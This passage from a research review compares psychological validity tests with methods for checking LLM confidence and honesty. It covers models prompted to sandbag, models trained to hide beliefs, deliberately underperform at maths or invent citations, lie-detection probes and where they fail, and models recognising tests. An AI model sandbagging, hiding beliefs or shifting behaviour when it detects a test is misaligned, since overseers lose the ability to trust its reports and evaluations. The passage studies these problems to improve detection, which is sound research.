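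Four models failed in that paper: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking and Gemma 3 1B. In a second paper on the same data, *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026), only the first three failed, because the interval around Gemma's RBS included zero. The second paper tested the screen against *selective prediction*, using only the answers a model is most confident about. Its main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5. Models classed as valid averaged 0.624, and those classed as invalid averaged 0.357.

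Cacioli has since withdrawn that result. A corrected paper dated November 2026, *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026), replaces both earlier ones. The 0.357 was the average of 0.522, 0.518 and 0.031, and the 0.031, for DeepSeek-R1, came from a scoring error. R1 had declined to answer 71 of 72 free-text questions, and the software had recorded them as wrong answers that the model kept and bet on.

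The test was also close to circular, because it used the same questions and the same keep-or-withdraw choices as the screen. For a two-way choice, the AUROC is just another form of RBS:

AUROC = (1 − RBS) / 2

A model that fails the screen with a positive RBS must have an AUROC below 0.5. The bets add a little independent information, but not enough to test the screen properly.

The corrected analysis drops the free-text questions, which the software had also graded badly, and keeps 452 questions. Fifteen models are now valid, four are indeterminate, and one, R1, is invalid because it withdrew 95% of its right answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers and Qwen Thinking kept 26 of 27, but both are indeterminate because they made too few errors to rule out a lower true rate. Even a model that keeps every wrong answer has to make at least 35 errors before the screen can class it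 as invalid on L.

The earlier rules also passed programs that choose at random which answers to keep. A program that keeps a random 80% of its answers will keep about 80% of the wrong ones and withdraw about 20% of the right ones. Both rates are within the limits, and its RBS will fall slightly above or below zero by chance. In simulations, about half of these programs passed. The screen had no equivalent of VRIN, the MMPI's check for random answers. Cacioli now requires RBS to be clearly below zero, and only 2% to 3% of the random programs pass.

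The new version is more careful, but it is still one author's work on one set of answers, and he changed the rules after seeing those answers. When he applied the screen to random halves of the questions, only 6 of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time.

The verdicts also depend on the question format. R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Thinking did well when they rated their confidence from 0 to 100 on a set of exam questions, with AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.77. Three Gemma models that had passed the keep-or-withdraw version scored only 0.50 to 0.58 on this format. Across the 20 models, results on the two formats were almost uncorrelated (−0.07).

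When a model states its confidence as a number, whether it passes the screen depends as much on the cut score as on the model. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026), all seven small models failed when the screen counted 50 or more as high confidence. On average, they stated confidence of at least 95 on 92% of questions. In the corrected paper, 24 of 33 models failed at a cut of 50, but 28 or 29 passed with the cut between 90 and 95. A failure at 50 means that the model's stated confidence is useless when split at 50, though higher confidence may still go with better answers.

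These indices measure whether a model is more confident when it is correct, which is narrower than honesty. A model could withdraw all of its wrong answers on a physics test, keep all of its correct ones, and still misreport what it did with a user's files.

### Scores below chance

Below-chance scoring carries over to models better than most designs because it needs no reference group and the answer key is certain. The model must be able to do the task, since it can't systematically avoid correct answers that it can't identify. A researcher can check this ability by first giving the model the same questions with ordinary instructions.

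In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried this on three small models with 500 exam questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so guessing would get about 10% right. The table shows the percentage correct in psychology.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63% | 62% | 5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 63% | 60% | 3% |
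| Llama-3-8B | 58% | 42% | 34% |

None of the models scored below chance in any subject when told to underperform. Qwen and Phi largely ignored the instruction. Llama followed it by favouring two answer positions, choosing E or F 58% of the time. In physics, this raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points on questions whose right answer was E.

Qwen and Phi could clearly identify the right answers well enough to avoid them, because they did so when told to pick the least likely answer. An ordinary score is therefore no evidence that a model is performing as well as it can. A very low score is still strong evidence that a model can identify the right answer, but it isn't evidence of an intention to deceive, since these models were following instructions.

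Two changes would make the design more sensitive. Using two options, as the TOMM does, instead of ten would raise the chance score to 50% and leave much more room for scores to fall below it. Shuffling the options would keep a habit of choosing E from being mistaken for knowledge or avoidance. Cacioli suggests looking for a shift in the positions a model chooses. That check would have detected Llama's underperformance immediately, but results from one small model are little evidence that others would underperform in the same way.

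### Models trained to misreport

Researchers cannot create a real human malingerer, but they can train a model to misreport and then test whether a detector identifies the misreporting. This looks like a known-groups design in which the researcher controls group membership, although it is difficult to show that the trained model is misreporting.

Smith and colleagues describe three ways a researcher can misjudge whether a model is lying. The model may be producing a trained reflex, such as giving wrong answers to anyone called Alice. It may be playing a part, as when a prompt casts it as a secret agent questioned by the President and it replies with stage directions about its posture. Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes, as with Gemini and Qwen. They conclude that training does not solve the problem, because training directly shapes what a model does, and a researcher still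 has to find out what the model believes.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of models that were supposed to deny beliefs they held, and found little evidence that most of them held those beliefs. One model had learned to treat the user as female and hide it, but on new tasks it assumed 23% of the time that the user was male. If a detector fails to flag that model's denials, the detector may be poor or the model may not be lying.

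The three researchers, at Britain's AI Security Institute, trained 13 models from two versions of Qwen. Some hid a belief about the user's sex, some deliberately did badly at maths, and others had hidden habits such as inventing citations. Each wrote out its reasoning before it answered, and the researchers kept only training examples in which the reasoning showed the belief. They also tested some models on new tasks. One model denied knowing the user's sex, but used feminine endings when it translated the user's sentence into French. Like the video of a claimant at work, the translation is evidence from behaviour.

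They then compared detectors on these models and on models that were lying because a prompt had told them to:

- The Apollo probe is a classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it gives its answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied and reads the activity as it says yes or no.
- The unrelated-questions test asks 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects and looks for a pattern in the answers. Like the MMPI's RBS, it can use questions that have no obvious connection with lying.

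The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity at a fixed cut score, and AUROC, which here is the probability that a lie scores higher than an honest answer.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
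| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three did much worse on the trained models, as validity tests often do when researchers move from simulators to real examinees. Part of the drop comes from the cut score. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy is close to chance, but its AUROC of 0.75 means lies still tended to score higher than honest answers.

Training may not be the only cause. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to hide the user's sex, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions also did badly, so they seem to have trouble detecting this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe still reached 0.85, which suggests training caused its later drop.

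A fourth detector, a separate model that read the reasoning as well as the answer, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues point out that this result is partly circular, because they had also used the reasoning to confirm the beliefs. Leonhard criticised validity studies in people for the same flaw.

The main objection to all these results, which Cooney and colleagues also raise, is that a model trained to misreport may not resemble one that came to do so without being deliberately trained to. They made their models by writing instructions for the hidden behaviour, collecting the replies, and training on those replies without the instructions. The resulting models may therefore still resemble a model that is following a prompt. Misreporting that arose at some other stage of training might look quite different inside the model.

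The objection casts more doubt on a detector's successes than on its failures. A probe that catches every well-confirmed lie in a trained model may still miss lies that nobody planned, but missing a well-confirmed lie is a real weakness, whatever other models are like. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have the confirmed examples of strategic deception needed to settle the matter. They suggest testing whether a model's story changes with what its listener seems to know, since a reflexive answer would stay the same.

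### Awareness of being tested

Smith and colleagues also examined whether models can recognise a test. They showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the instructions from an honesty test called MASK and asked what job the person who wrote them most likely had. Gemini very often named an AI researcher or engineer, which it seldom did for instructions that real users had written. The question itself may have prompted Gemini to suspect a test, so this does not prove that Gemini thinks about being tested while it takes the test.

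A model's awareness that it is being tested resembles coaching, but a coached claimant knows both that a check is coming and how to pass it. Rüsseler and colleagues' simulators escaped detection more often only if they had advice about how the tests work. Similarly, a model that recognises a test can distort the result only if it has also learned which answers look good. Models have apparently learned this for personality questionnaires, since GPT-4's answers became more flattering when Salecha and colleagues told it what the survey was.

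In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli compares coaching with training that rewards a model for replies people prefer. Both can change the answers before the test begins. Researchers can compare coached claimants with uncoached ones. But this kind of training is so common among chat models that a similar untrained group is hard to find. A coached claimant also has a goal of their own, while a model may only be producing the kind of answer that usually follows such a question.

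Researchers can ask a model the same question in two fresh conversations, one with signs of a test and one without, whereas a person who has learned about a validity scale cannot forget it. If the model's answers differ, recognising the test probably affected them. If they match, the model may have recognised both versions as tests, so the version without signs of a test should be as close as possible to a request that a real user has sent.
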